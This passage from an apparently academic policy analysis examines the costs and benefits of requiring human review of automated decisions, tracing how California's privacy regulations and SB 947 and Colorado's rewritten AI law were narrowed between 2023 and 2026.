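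The effect on apps was larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as a result of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they had got from apps, not counting the value of the privacy they gained.

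The losses were smaller for firms in general. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies that were more and less exposed to European customers, and found that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2%. Large technology companies were hardly affected, while small ones lost nearly twice as much profit as the average firm. This fits CalChamber's warning that compliance favours big companies, at least for privacy law as a whole.

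These results are strong evidence that regulating data has costs, but they do not show that human review is expensive, because the GDPR introduced many requirements at once. It tightened the rules on consent, gave people rights to see and delete their data, required firms to keep records and report breaches, and allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A developer who withdrew a torch app in 2018 was probably worried about the data the app collected rather than about human review, since the app is unlikely to have been used to make important decisions about anyone.

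The EU's 1995 data protection directive already included a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. A study that compares the years before and after 2018 therefore compares two periods in which such a rule existed, and its result leaves out any costs the rule was already imposing in 2017. The GDPR's heavier fines may have led some firms to take the old rule seriously for the first time, so the rule could still have had some effect after 2018, but none of the three studies separates that effect from those of the rest of the GDPR.

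SB 947 may allow a cleaner test because it covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. A researcher could follow the same California employers after July 2027 and see whether they cut back on software for dismissals while continuing to adopt it for hiring. State taxes, wages and housing costs would affect both uses alike. The test would still measure only the combined effect of the human check and the notices and data access that come with it.

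### The Draghi report

European opponents of regulation often cite *The future of European competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector and named regulation as one of the causes. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and noted that over half of Europe's smaller businesses call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge.

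Counts of laws and regulators show that the system is complicated, but not what any one rule costs. Surveys of business owners have a similar weakness, because few owners say they want more paperwork. Draghi also blamed other causes, including a divided internal market, a shortage of capital for growing firms and expensive energy, so his report doesn't show how much lighter regulation alone would narrow the gap.

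In a speech a year later, he said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones. The figure matches a result in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), who used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing, which the researchers judged equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data.

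This is good evidence about storing and processing data. But a bank that must let an employee reconsider a refused loan can keep just as much data as before. The human-decision requirement raises the cost of acting on that data without a person. If Europe's difficulty is that data is expensive, relaxing the rule on automated decisions would do little to help.

### What a prevented mistake is worth

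Every estimate so far counts the cost of compliance but leaves out most of the benefits. Behnke and colleagues wrote that the "vast majority" of the expected benefits could not be quantified, and they gave no figure for the benefits of the rules on automated decisions. The benefits they listed were less discrimination in hiring, better data, more control for consumers, lower staff turnover, and better health among people spared unfair treatment.

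One benefit can at least be set against its cost. Let *h* be the hours a review takes and *w* the hourly wage, and let *e* again be the software's error rate and *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The cost of preventing one mistake is then:

*hw* / (*ec*)

If software is wrong about 5% of the dismissals it recommends and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes, it takes 40 reviews to prevent one wrongful dismissal. At 6 to 12 hours each and $75 an hour, the committee's figure, those 40 reviews cost $18,000 to $36,000. Preventing the dismissal saves $25,000 in lost pay for a worker who earns $50,000 a year and would otherwise have been unemployed for six months, so the reviews roughly break even on pay alone.

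The result depends heavily on how long a review takes. If one phone call to the driver settles most cases within an hour, preventing a wrongful dismissal costs $3,000, and the review is well worth the money. If the software improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the longer reviews cost $45,000 to $90,000 for each mistake prevented. So a fixed duty to review becomes worse value as the software improves, unless reviews also get shorter.

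This sum omits several costs and benefits. The employer keeps a worker it had no good reason to dismiss and avoids the cost of hiring a replacement. It may also learn that its software misreads locked gates, and fixing that fault would prevent later mistakes without any review. But the reviewer will also sometimes keep a worker who should have been dismissed. The worker's lost pay is also not entirely a loss to society, since the employer would have hired someone else for the job.

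The effect of reviews on lawsuits is even harder to measure. A manager who has gathered independent evidence gives the employer a better defence, and a worker who has had a proper answer may never call a lawyer. At $10,500 a day, a five-day trial costs the public $52,500 for the courtroom alone, as much as an employer would spend on 58 to 117 of the longer reviews. But the review also produces documents, some of which will help the worker's lawyer. Measuring the net effect would require counting lawsuits that never happened, and an employer that faced fewer lawsuits might also have changed its software or its managers in the same year.

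Economists can estimate the value of things that nobody sells. They could ask workers how much pay they would give up for the right to have a person hear them before a dismissal, or check whether jobs that offer this right attract applicants at lower wages. The answers would depend on what people can afford. A warehouse worker who could spare $5 a month for a hearing may need it more than an executive who would pay $500, but adding up these sums would treat the executive's hearing as a hundred times more valuable.

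## California's rules on automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, California regulators and legislators worked on three sets of rules that would give people some claim to a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote regulations for businesses. Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote two bills about decisions at work, SB 7 and then SB 947. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1018, which also covered housing, credit, health care and criminal justice. AB 1018 died. The regulations and SB 947 became law only after their authors narrowed them, and some of the most important changes involved only a word or two.

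### From "facilitate" to "replace"

California's privacy law orders the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write rules that let people opt out of automated decisions and find out how businesses make them. The agency therefore had to decide which decisions count as automated. It announced a first draft in *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (November 2023). The National Law Review reported that the draft covered systems that use personal information to "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decision-making". This wording was broad, because almost any software that a manager consults facilitates a decision in some way.

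By July 2024 the agency had limited this to technology that "substantially" facilitates a human decision. The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explained that technology met this test only if a person used its output as "a key factor", and gave the example of a score that serves as a primary factor. The CPPA's formal proposal of 22 November 2024, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), kept this wording.

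The agency then took comments for nearly three months and held two public hearings. On 9 May 2025 it replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", and its board adopted the regulations on 24 July. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

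This is an odd use of "substantially", which normally means "mostly" but here seems to mean "entirely". But a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, so a dismissal can be legally automated even if a manager approved it.

The firm in the earlier example dismisses a hundred people a year, five with no human involvement and forty after a manager has looked at a score and little else. The 2024 draft would have covered these forty-five dismissals, because the score was at least a key factor in each. The final text clearly covers the five and probably covers most of the forty, since a manager who looks at little besides the score has not analysed the other relevant information.

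The clearest loss is in cases where a person could overrule a score but defers to it. The draft covered the decision of a trained manager with full authority who reads the personnel file and then follows the score because she trusts it more than her own judgement, but the final text does not.

The agency wanted to concentrate on riskier uses, make compliance simpler, and bring its definition closer to those of other jurisdictions, as commenters had asked. It added that it might revisit the definition later. Simplicity and consistency benefit a business that operates in several states. The claim about risk is more doubtful, because people in experiments often follow wrong advice even when they have the information to reject it.

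Other cuts in May 2025 attracted less attention. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from its list of significant decisions. It dropped a duty to notify people after a decision went against them, and it no longer required businesses to consider the need for human involvement when they assess a system's risks. One change made the rules stricter by removing an exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for security, fraud prevention or safety.

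### The agency's answer to the loophole objection

Critics had warned about self-assessment before the change of May 2025. In February 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed to New York City, where a local law requires audits and notices for some hiring software. According to the CDT's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates Cyber Risk ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025), researchers looked at 391 employers and found audits for 5% of them and notices for 3%. Employers there publish nothing if they decide that their software does not "substantially" assist or replace a decision. The figures do not measure evasion, since some of the 391 may have used no such software, but when an employer publishes nothing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

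CDT was writing about the broader draft, so going back to "substantially facilitate" would not have solved this problem. The employer would still have had to decide whether a score was a key factor.

After the May changes, critics argued that "even glancing involvement" by a person would now take a decision outside the rules. Some asked the CPPA to cover any system that assists a decision. Others would have accepted the new definition if it required the reviewer to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency turned down both requests and gave its reasons in *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises the comments and its replies.

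The agency replied that its definition sets "a clear performance-based standard", which depends on whether the person actually carried out the review. A business could not "self-certify out of coverage", because it would break the law by using the technology without real human involvement and ignoring the rules. The agency considered time and resources already included in the definition, since nobody can analyse an output without them.

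That last point records the agency's view that a five-second glance is not analysis, and an investigator could cite it against a firm that gave one manager 200 dismissals to approve by Friday. Putting the words in the regulation would have been safer, because a court does not have to adopt the agency's reading.

The reply about self-certification is weaker. The critics knew that a sham review would be illegal, but they worried that nobody would find out. Under the final rules, businesses tell the agency how many risk assessments they have done and certify that they did them, but they hand over the full reports only if the agency or the Attorney General asks. A firm that wrongly believes its managers are involved will not send workers a notice about automated decisions, so its workers may not know they have anything to complain about. As a partial safeguard, some systems for observing employees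 need a risk assessment even if a person makes the final decision.

Business commenters wanted narrower rules than the agency adopted. One argued that the rules should apply only to fully automated systems. The agency answered that the privacy law does not limit its powers to "solely" automated decisions. Others proposed that a firm should count as having human involvement if its reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without having to look at each one. Under that wording, a company could have made one well-trained manager responsible for a thousand decisions without his opening any of the files. The agency refused, so the final text rules out the worst case its critics described.

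According to StateScoop, Newsom and industry groups urged the agency's board not to over-regulate AI, and the board removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the rules. The deletion probably has little practical effect, since the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces a human decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions, so nobody can yet say how firmly the agency will enforce its standard.

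### SB 7 and Newsom's objections

The amended text on the tracking site LegiPlex shows that SB 7 began as little more than a statement of intent to legislate on artificial intelligence. McNerney then added detailed workplace rules. Legislators narrowed these during 2025, for example by allowing appeals only in cases of discipline, dismissal or deactivation.

The version that passed barred employers from relying solely on software for these decisions and required a human reviewer when they relied on it primarily. The law firm Fisher Phillips complained in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that nobody had explained where primary reliance ends and sole reliance begins. For dismissals, this boundary matters less than it seems, because an employer on either side of it needs a person to examine the case, and a real examination means the employer is no longer relying solely on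 the software. The boundary between primary reliance and lesser reliance, which the bill also left undefined, matters far more because employers below it need no human review.

Newsom's veto message of 13 October 2025 objected mainly to other parts of the bill, including the notices and a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his argument that the ban would take away a useful way of rewarding good employees. If employers misused ratings, he wanted legislation that addressed those misuses specifically.

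He treated human review of dismissals differently. According to the Business Software Alliance, he objected to the timing and wanted to wait for the privacy agency's regulations, which he said would partly cover such decisions. That was accurate, but the agency had narrowed its rules five months earlier, leaving a significant gap. SB 7 would have required a review when a competent manager relied primarily on a score, a case the regulations did not cover.

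### How SB 947 changed in 2026

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. He left out the notices that SB 7 would have required before an employer used a system, including those to job applicants. According to a legislative analysis from April, the bill still banned relying mainly on customer ratings, although Newsom had singled out that ban. SB 947 was stricter than SB 7 in requiring an investigation whenever software helped with a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. CalChamber's coalition correctly complained that SB 947 undid amendments legislators had made to SB 7. Legislators restored the "primarily" trigger that spring.

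The version of 4 June still contained much that employers disliked. According to the Assembly labour committee's analysis for a hearing on 10 June, an employer that relied primarily on software had to have a reviewer conduct "an independent investigation". Workers could obtain a copy of the last 12 months of data behind the decision, and they or their union could sue for damages. The bill also restricted the use of personal data to set individual workers' pay.

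Legislators removed the right to sue on 16 June. By the time the Assembly's privacy committee considered that version a week later, the limits on pay-setting and customer ratings were also gone. The committee then persuaded McNerney to broaden the bill by narrowing an exemption for federal government work. The exemption could have covered many ordinary contractors, and the amended version limited it to aircraft development, defence, national security and space.

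The last major changes came on 21 August, ten days before the bill's final vote, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The table compares the June version with the text Newsom signed.

| | Version of 4 June 2026 | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
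| The reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of data, the system's output, the supporting evidence, the vendor's name and any impact assessments | A "meaningful, objective description" of the worker's own data |
| Who can bring a case | The Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers and their unions | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
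| Who has to prove reliance on the software | No special rule | Once a case shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely on it primarily or that it complied |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban |

Until July, SB 947 would have barred employers from using software to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. Legislators then changed "or" to "and", and in August they deleted the separate ban on predicting workers' behaviour. The privacy committee had described a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups of workers or workplaces that seem likely to organise. Under the signed text, an employer may not use software to break labour law, or to predict union activity and punish someone for it, but the prediction alone is no longer forbidden.

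### What the reviewer has to do

The signed text requires much less of the reviewer than the June version did. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". Performance evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews are also acceptable, but the law lists them only as examples.

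Suppose software recommends dismissing an employed delivery driver whose parcels are often late. An independent investigation would presumably have included asking the driver why. Under the signed text, a manager could check the delivery log behind the score, see that the parcels did arrive late and confirm the dismissal. That check goes beyond repeating the score and might catch a clerical error, but it would not show that locked gates had delayed the driver.

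Another provision partly makes up for this by barring the employer from using the output to discipline or dismiss the worker if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A lateness score that leaves out the locked gates is surely incomplete. So the driver is well protected if somebody asks him for an explanation, which the law doesn't require.

Letting managers rely on the system's own data solves a problem that CalChamber had raised. An employer can now use the sensor readings behind the alerts to support dismissing a forklift driver who drives safely only while a manager is watching. A narrower clause could have allowed this for safety equipment while requiring managers to hear the worker's side in other cases.

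The reviewer also needs fewer qualifications under SB 947 than under the privacy regulations. The employer must only "direct a human" to corroborate the decision, whereas the CPPA requires someone who understands the output and can change the result. But an SB 947 reviewer's conclusion has legal force, so even a junior employee who finds the score misleading can, on paper, stop the employer from using it. The employer could still dismiss the worker on other grounds, and a junior reviewer might hesitate to contradict a boss who wants the worker gone.

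Employers may go further than the law requires. CDF Labor Law advised them that a manager "will need to review" evaluations, files, work samples, peer reviews and interviews. Not all of that is required, but a cautious personnel department might do it anyway. If many do, workers will get something close to the investigation that legislators took out.

### Who is covered and who can enforce the law

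Removing contractors from SB 947 excluded most of the people in the advocates' examples, such as the Amazon Flex drivers in the unions' 2025 letter. In June, the Assembly's labour committee relayed McNerney's examples, which included nurses working through the ShiftKey app and an Uber Eats driver who was suspended after facial recognition software failed to recognise him. These workers are usually treated as contractors, so the signed law will help them only if they can show that they are legally employees.

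McNerney's other example of a lost job is closer to what the law covers. An error in an employer's system locked a software developer in California out of his building and his computer, with no human involvement. He got his job back after three weeks without pay. An employee in his position would now have a strong case, because an employer may not rely solely on software to dismiss someone.

The privacy agency's regulations cover independent contractors as well as employees. From January 2027, a driver whom an app cuts off without human involvement should be able to opt out of such decisions or appeal to a person. Those rights do not apply if a trained employee considers the relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. SB 947's rule on primary reliance would have protected drivers in such cases if legislators had kept deactivation in the bill.

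Covered employees will depend on public officials to enforce the law. The June version provided that the Labor Commissioner "shall" enforce it, but the signed text uses "may". Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. At the earlier estimate of 6 to 12 hours at $75 an hour, a review costs the employer $450 to $900. An employer that considered only the penalty would therefore have little financial reason to carry out the longer reviews, especially if it expected to escape detection. The other possible consequences are more serious. The Commissioner can seek temporary relief for the worker, courts can award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies.

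The main improvement for workers in the August text is that it shifts the burden of proof to employers. Once an official has shown that an employer used a system, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Without this shift, the official would have to prove how much a manager relied on the system, and the text still does not define "primarily". Employers that keep no record of how a manager reached a decision may find it difficult to meet this burden.

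However, the clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It begins with systems used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators had deleted deactivation almost everywhere else, and mentions termination only later. An employer's lawyer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases. A court might well reject that reading, which would defeat much of the clause's purpose, but the legislature could have prevented the argument by changing one word.

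Workers may also find it hard to know that they have a case. Employers have to send a notice only when they have relied primarily on software, and they are the first to judge whether they did. A dismissed worker who receives no notice may not know whether the employer made a full inquiry or misjudged its reliance on software. The worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, but would first have to suspect that software was involved.

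An employer and a union can also agree to waive SB 947 if their contract does so explicitly and contains its own protection from algorithmic management. This lets the union trade the review required by the law for something it values more, such as an arbitration hearing before any dismissal. But a weak union could accept a bad deal for its members, since the law doesn't say how much protection the contract must provide.

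### AB 1018

AB 1018 would have covered far more kinds of decisions than SB 947, and it relied on reviewing decisions after they were made. Legislators removed a right to opt out of automated decisions from the bill in the summer of 2025, shelved the bill later that year, and narrowed it again in August 2026.

According to the Business Software Alliance, the bill as it stood on 25 August 2026 would generally have required an organisation to tell people before using a covered system to make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the organisation would have had to explain what information the system assessed, what it output and whether human judgement played any part. People could then have corrected mistakes in their data and appealed.

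These post-decision duties applied whenever a system "facilitated" a decision, which is close to the wording the privacy agency started with in 2023. A broad trigger makes more sense for these duties than for a rule requiring a person to check every decision in advance. Most people who get a loan have no reason to appeal, so a bank would need reviewers only for some of the applicants it turned down.

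AB 1018 then failed, which removed one of the overlapping frameworks the alliance had complained about and left borrowers and tenants with only the privacy agency's rules. Those rules require a bank that rejects a loan application by software alone to offer an opt-out or an appeal. If a qualified loan officer reads the application and then follows the software's advice, the rules give the applicant no right to another review, whereas AB 1018 would have given the applicant an appeal.

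### Doctors and lawyers

Newsom also signed laws in 2026 that protect the authority of particular professions. One of the health care bills, AB 1979, keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says new protections will ensure doctors and other licensed providers can use their own judgement when AI is used in a patient's care. Developers of clinical decision tools must also take reasonable steps to reduce bias they know about or could predict. Another new law bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement, entirely to AI.

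These laws assign the decision to a licensed professional who already has a duty to the patient or client and could lose their licence. That makes it easier to hold someone accountable than under SB 947, where the reviewer may be any member of staff. But patients don't gain a right to have a second person review the decision. A doctor's freedom to disagree with the software also makes little difference if she has eight minutes for each patient and the software is usually right.

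The professions have an interest in such rules, which protect their work as well as their patients. That interest helps explain why the rules may be easier to pass than a law about warehouse workers, though it does not make the rules wrong. Doctors are also asking to keep authority they already have, whereas most private employees in California never had a right to a considered decision before an employer dismissed them.

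### Newsom, the unions and 2028

Two days after McNerney introduced SB 947, union leaders gathered near the state capitol to pressure Newsom, who was considered a possible presidential candidate in 2028. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, came with the heads of five state federations, CalMatters reported. Some were from states that vote early in the presidential primaries, such as Iowa, or from states that hoped to. The leaders said Newsom would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026).

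The technology industry also applied pressure. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reported that companies and investors, including Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, had set up political committees to support candidates who favoured AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students she would not want to be "the governor who caused a recession", especially with a federal campaign in prospect. A spokesperson for Newsom said the governor had already led California to the most comprehensive and pro-worker approach to AI in the country.

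On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947 and three other bills that the state's union federation had promoted: two on workplace surveillance and SB 951, on layoffs caused by technology. He also mocked the White House, which had begun calling AI "super intelligence", by signing an order that California would keep calling it artificial intelligence.

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill less than a year before he signed SB 947. McNerney had since removed the notices and the ratings ban that Newsom had criticised, so Newsom could sign without contradicting most of the veto message. Signing did contradict his argument for waiting for the privacy regulations, because businesses did not yet have to comply with the relevant ones. The unions' campaign may have made him less willing to wait, but he might have accepted the August version without it.

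Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state federation, welcomed the four laws as a beginning and said unions must "continue to push for regulations". Coverage for app drivers would be an obvious next goal, since SB 947 included them until ten days before the final vote.

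## Colorado's rewritten law and the federal effort to override state rules

Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in May 2024, over a year before California's privacy agency adopted its rules. It replaced the law two years later without ever enforcing it. The original law, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it to 30 June, and on 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement during a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

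### What the legislature removed and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was mainly meant to prevent discrimination. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and organisations using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Organisations using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's likely effects every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains none of these duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

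Each impact assessment would also have had to describe the organisation's process for human oversight of the system. Nothing in the new law is as close to Green's proposal, which would make an agency justify a system before using it.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duties begin | The system makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | The system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
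| Notice before a decision | Sent directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data | A plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more about the system and data on request |
| Correction | Any incorrect personal data the system used | Factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
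| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible", unless an appeal would be against the person's interests | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Standard of review | None | A trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, who considers the available evidence and "does not default to the system output" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving 60 days to correct a violation (until 2030) |

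The new qualifier on human review matters because cost was no excuse under the old wording. Having an employee read a rejected loan application is nearly always technically feasible, even if the bank would lose money on it. Under the new wording, the bank can argue that the expense makes a review unreasonable.

However, the new law requires more of the reviews that do take place. Under the old law, an untrained employee might have glanced at the score and confirmed it. The rewrite therefore made human review less certain but probably more useful to those who get it.

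The trigger is still broad. It would cover the forty-five of the hundred dismissals in the earlier example that were based on little or nothing besides the software, and probably many of the other fifty-five, in which the score was one item among many. Unlike California's privacy regulations, Colorado's law has no general exemption for decisions in which a competent person took part. It also covers hiring, which SB 947 does not, but it provides for human review only on request.

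The exemptions changed too. SB 24-205 exempted health care organisations only for certain low-risk recommendations that took effect if a provider acted on them. SB 26-189 exempts most health care organisations from its main duties, except in employment decisions, so a patient may have no right to a review under this law. But legislators removed an exemption for banks whose regulators already imposed equivalent rules on AI.

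### Who asked for the changes

When Polis signed the first law, he warned that it could hold back innovation and urged the federal government to create a uniform framework, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*.

In December 2024 the Colorado Technology Association and its partners, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, sent a legislative task force their *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024). They wanted narrower definitions, a chance to correct violations and no duty to report their own discrimination. They also wanted to "redirect" the right to appeal into an opportunity to report concerns to the attorney general. A rejected tenant could then have helped start an investigation but would have had no right to make anyone reconsider the application.

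The Business Software Alliance was less hostile to appeals. Its edited text of the law, BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), deleted the reports to the attorney general and limited the law to systems designed or modified to make consequential decisions. But it kept the duty of care, the impact assessments and the original wording on human review. BSA's members sell software, and a bank that uses it would mostly pay for appeals against the bank's decisions itself.

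On the other side, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) asked legislators to keep the broad definitions, the impact assessments and the right to appeal to a human decision-maker. In a draft, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force recorded "firm disagreements" on several issues, for which it could not recommend substantive changes.

Sen. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, tried to amend it the following spring. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have removed the duty of care but kept the impact assessments. It would also have ended appeals for "competitive" decisions, such as a job that went to someone else, and for opportunities with a deadline fixed in advance. Those exclusions would probably have covered most hiring and university admissions. Rodriguez abandoned the bill because few of the groups involved supported it. Two more bills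 failed in a special session later that year, mainly over how developers and users should share liability, and legislators postponed the law instead.

Polis then appointed a working group of business, education, labour and civil rights representatives, which met from October 2025. Its proposal of 17 March 2026 introduced the words "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that some companies and educational institutions had earlier warned that unlimited appeals would tie up most of their staff. The new words addressed that complaint, though it is hard to establish who proposed them because the group met in private.

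Polis called the group's support unanimous. State Rep. Brianna Titone, who sponsored the 2024 law, said that no legislators took part and that she understood there were "a lot of yes with caveats" among the votes, according to StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the Colorado Technology Association, the state's hospital association, the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch and a disability coalition among the bill's supporters at its Senate hearing on 5 May. The Colorado Chamber asked for amendments, as did Consumer Reports and a local of the Communications Workers of America. The summary lists no witness who opposed the bill outright and does not give the reasons for the amendments. The committee approved the bill 5–0.

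Polis signed the bill 13 days after it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). That left outsiders little time to renegotiate the working group's deal. Still, at least the period for correcting violations changed, from the 90 days the group had proposed to 60 in the law.

The rewritten law gave business groups much of what they had asked for in 2024, including the chance to correct violations and an end to self-reporting. The Colorado groups failed to replace the appeal with a complaint to the attorney general. The overlap between the business groups' requests and the new law is evidence of influence, but the sponsor, the governor and a federal court had also put pressure on the old law.

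### Why human review survived

Cost is the obvious explanation. A company must pay for an impact assessment every year even if nobody complains, but pays for a review only when someone asks for one. The new qualifier also lets it refuse some of the most expensive reviews.

But the requests from December 2024 do not fit this explanation well. Neither the Business Software Alliance's text nor the Colorado groups' list of key proposals called for ending impact assessments. The rewritten law dropped them anyway, though the alliance had been willing to keep them. It also kept the appeal, which the Colorado groups had wanted to end.

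The structure of the old law may partly explain this. If an organisation followed the law's requirements, including the assessments, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care. Once the working group dropped the duty of care, businesses no longer needed that protection. But the assessments could still have served other purposes, and Rodriguez's 2025 bill would have kept them without the duty.

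Human review is also easier to defend in public than a risk management programme. Someone who has lost a flat because of a mistaken record can see why a person should review the decision. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defended the bill by saying that people denied housing or a job deserve to know why and to have "an opportunity to correct mistakes". Legislators would have found it harder to justify removing that opportunity than removing an annual report.

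Another explanation is that the federal government had begun to target the discrimination duties. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. The order contained no such objection to appeals to a person. It came during the working group's talks, so the group's members had a reason to give up the discrimination duties first. However, Rodriguez had proposed dropping the duty of care months before the order.

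These explanations are compatible, but the deal probably depended on the qualifier. Businesses accepted a right whose cost they could dispute case by case, and advocates kept one that the attorney general could strengthen by regulation.

### The dispute over "commercially reasonable"

Attorney General Phil Weiser proposed rules on 11 August 2026 to strengthen the law's human review requirement. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make an organisation prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. Relevant factors would include the harm to the person, whether that harm can be reversed, the organisation's size and the cost of the review.

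The rules would presume that a review was reasonable if the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The organisation could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. In the department's example, software advises a property company not to renew a tenant's lease, partly because of alleged violations of which an investigation had cleared her. Running the software again would not help, because it would still not have the investigation's finding. A person would have to consider the tenant's evidence, and the presumption would apply because she is losing her home.

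The proposal would also require an independent reviewer where feasible, protect reviewers from retaliation and forbid them to use automated decision software in the review. These rules address rubber-stamping and automation bias more directly than the statute does.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked the department to drop the requirement for independence and the ban on automated help, and to state that employment is not in itself a basic human need. He also asked it to keep commercial reasonableness as "a meaningful constraint, not merely a burden-shifting device".

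Some of these objections have merit. A firm with three employees may have nobody independent to ask, although the words "whenever feasible" already allow for this. The ban on automated help may be too strict, since such help made reviewers faster and more accurate in the debt-case experiment. Crenshaw also wanted the rules to say that a review can be meaningful even if it confirms the software's decision, which is true at least when the software is accurate.

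The "safe harbor" he requested would weaken the law more. Businesses that complied with similar rules elsewhere, such as California's privacy regulations, would be presumed to comply with Colorado's. If that presumption covered a bank whose decisions were exempt from California's rules because a human was involved, a rejected applicant could lose the review that Colorado's law would otherwise give her.

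Crenshaw also asked the department to define when human involvement means that software has not "materially" influenced a decision. Such a definition could narrow the trigger without a vote in the legislature. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, shortly before Weiser leaves office, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce them. That decision is especially important because people refused a review cannot sue under the new law.

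### Moving the dispute to Washington

Opponents of a state law can also ask Congress to override it. Overriding state or local law with law made at a higher level is called pre-emption. It appeals to businesses that operate nationally because it would end the differences between states that they complain about. It would also save opponents from having to win the same argument repeatedly.

Supporters of human review have to persuade one legislature at a time, and a Colorado law doesn't protect workers in Texas. A single federal statute could override every state's rule at once. If Congress didn't replace those rules, employers and lenders across the country would regain the legal freedom they had before the states acted. The disability coalition that testified in Denver would also find it harder to get the attention of Congress than a national business federation would.

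However, the groups seeking pre-emption must themselves change the law. They need majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and normally the president's signature. Bloomfield expects such veto points to help defenders of the status quo, and in this case they protect the state laws. Under the legal baseline used here, groups that ask Congress to cancel Colorado's rule are challengers, not norm antipreneurs.

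Even a failed attempt to override state rules may help the opponents of those rules. A legislator who expects Congress to act may see little point in passing a state law that could soon be void, and a company may put off hiring human reviewers. Such delays are hard to measure because legislators rarely announce that they have dropped a bill for fear of a federal one.

### What the federal proposals would reach

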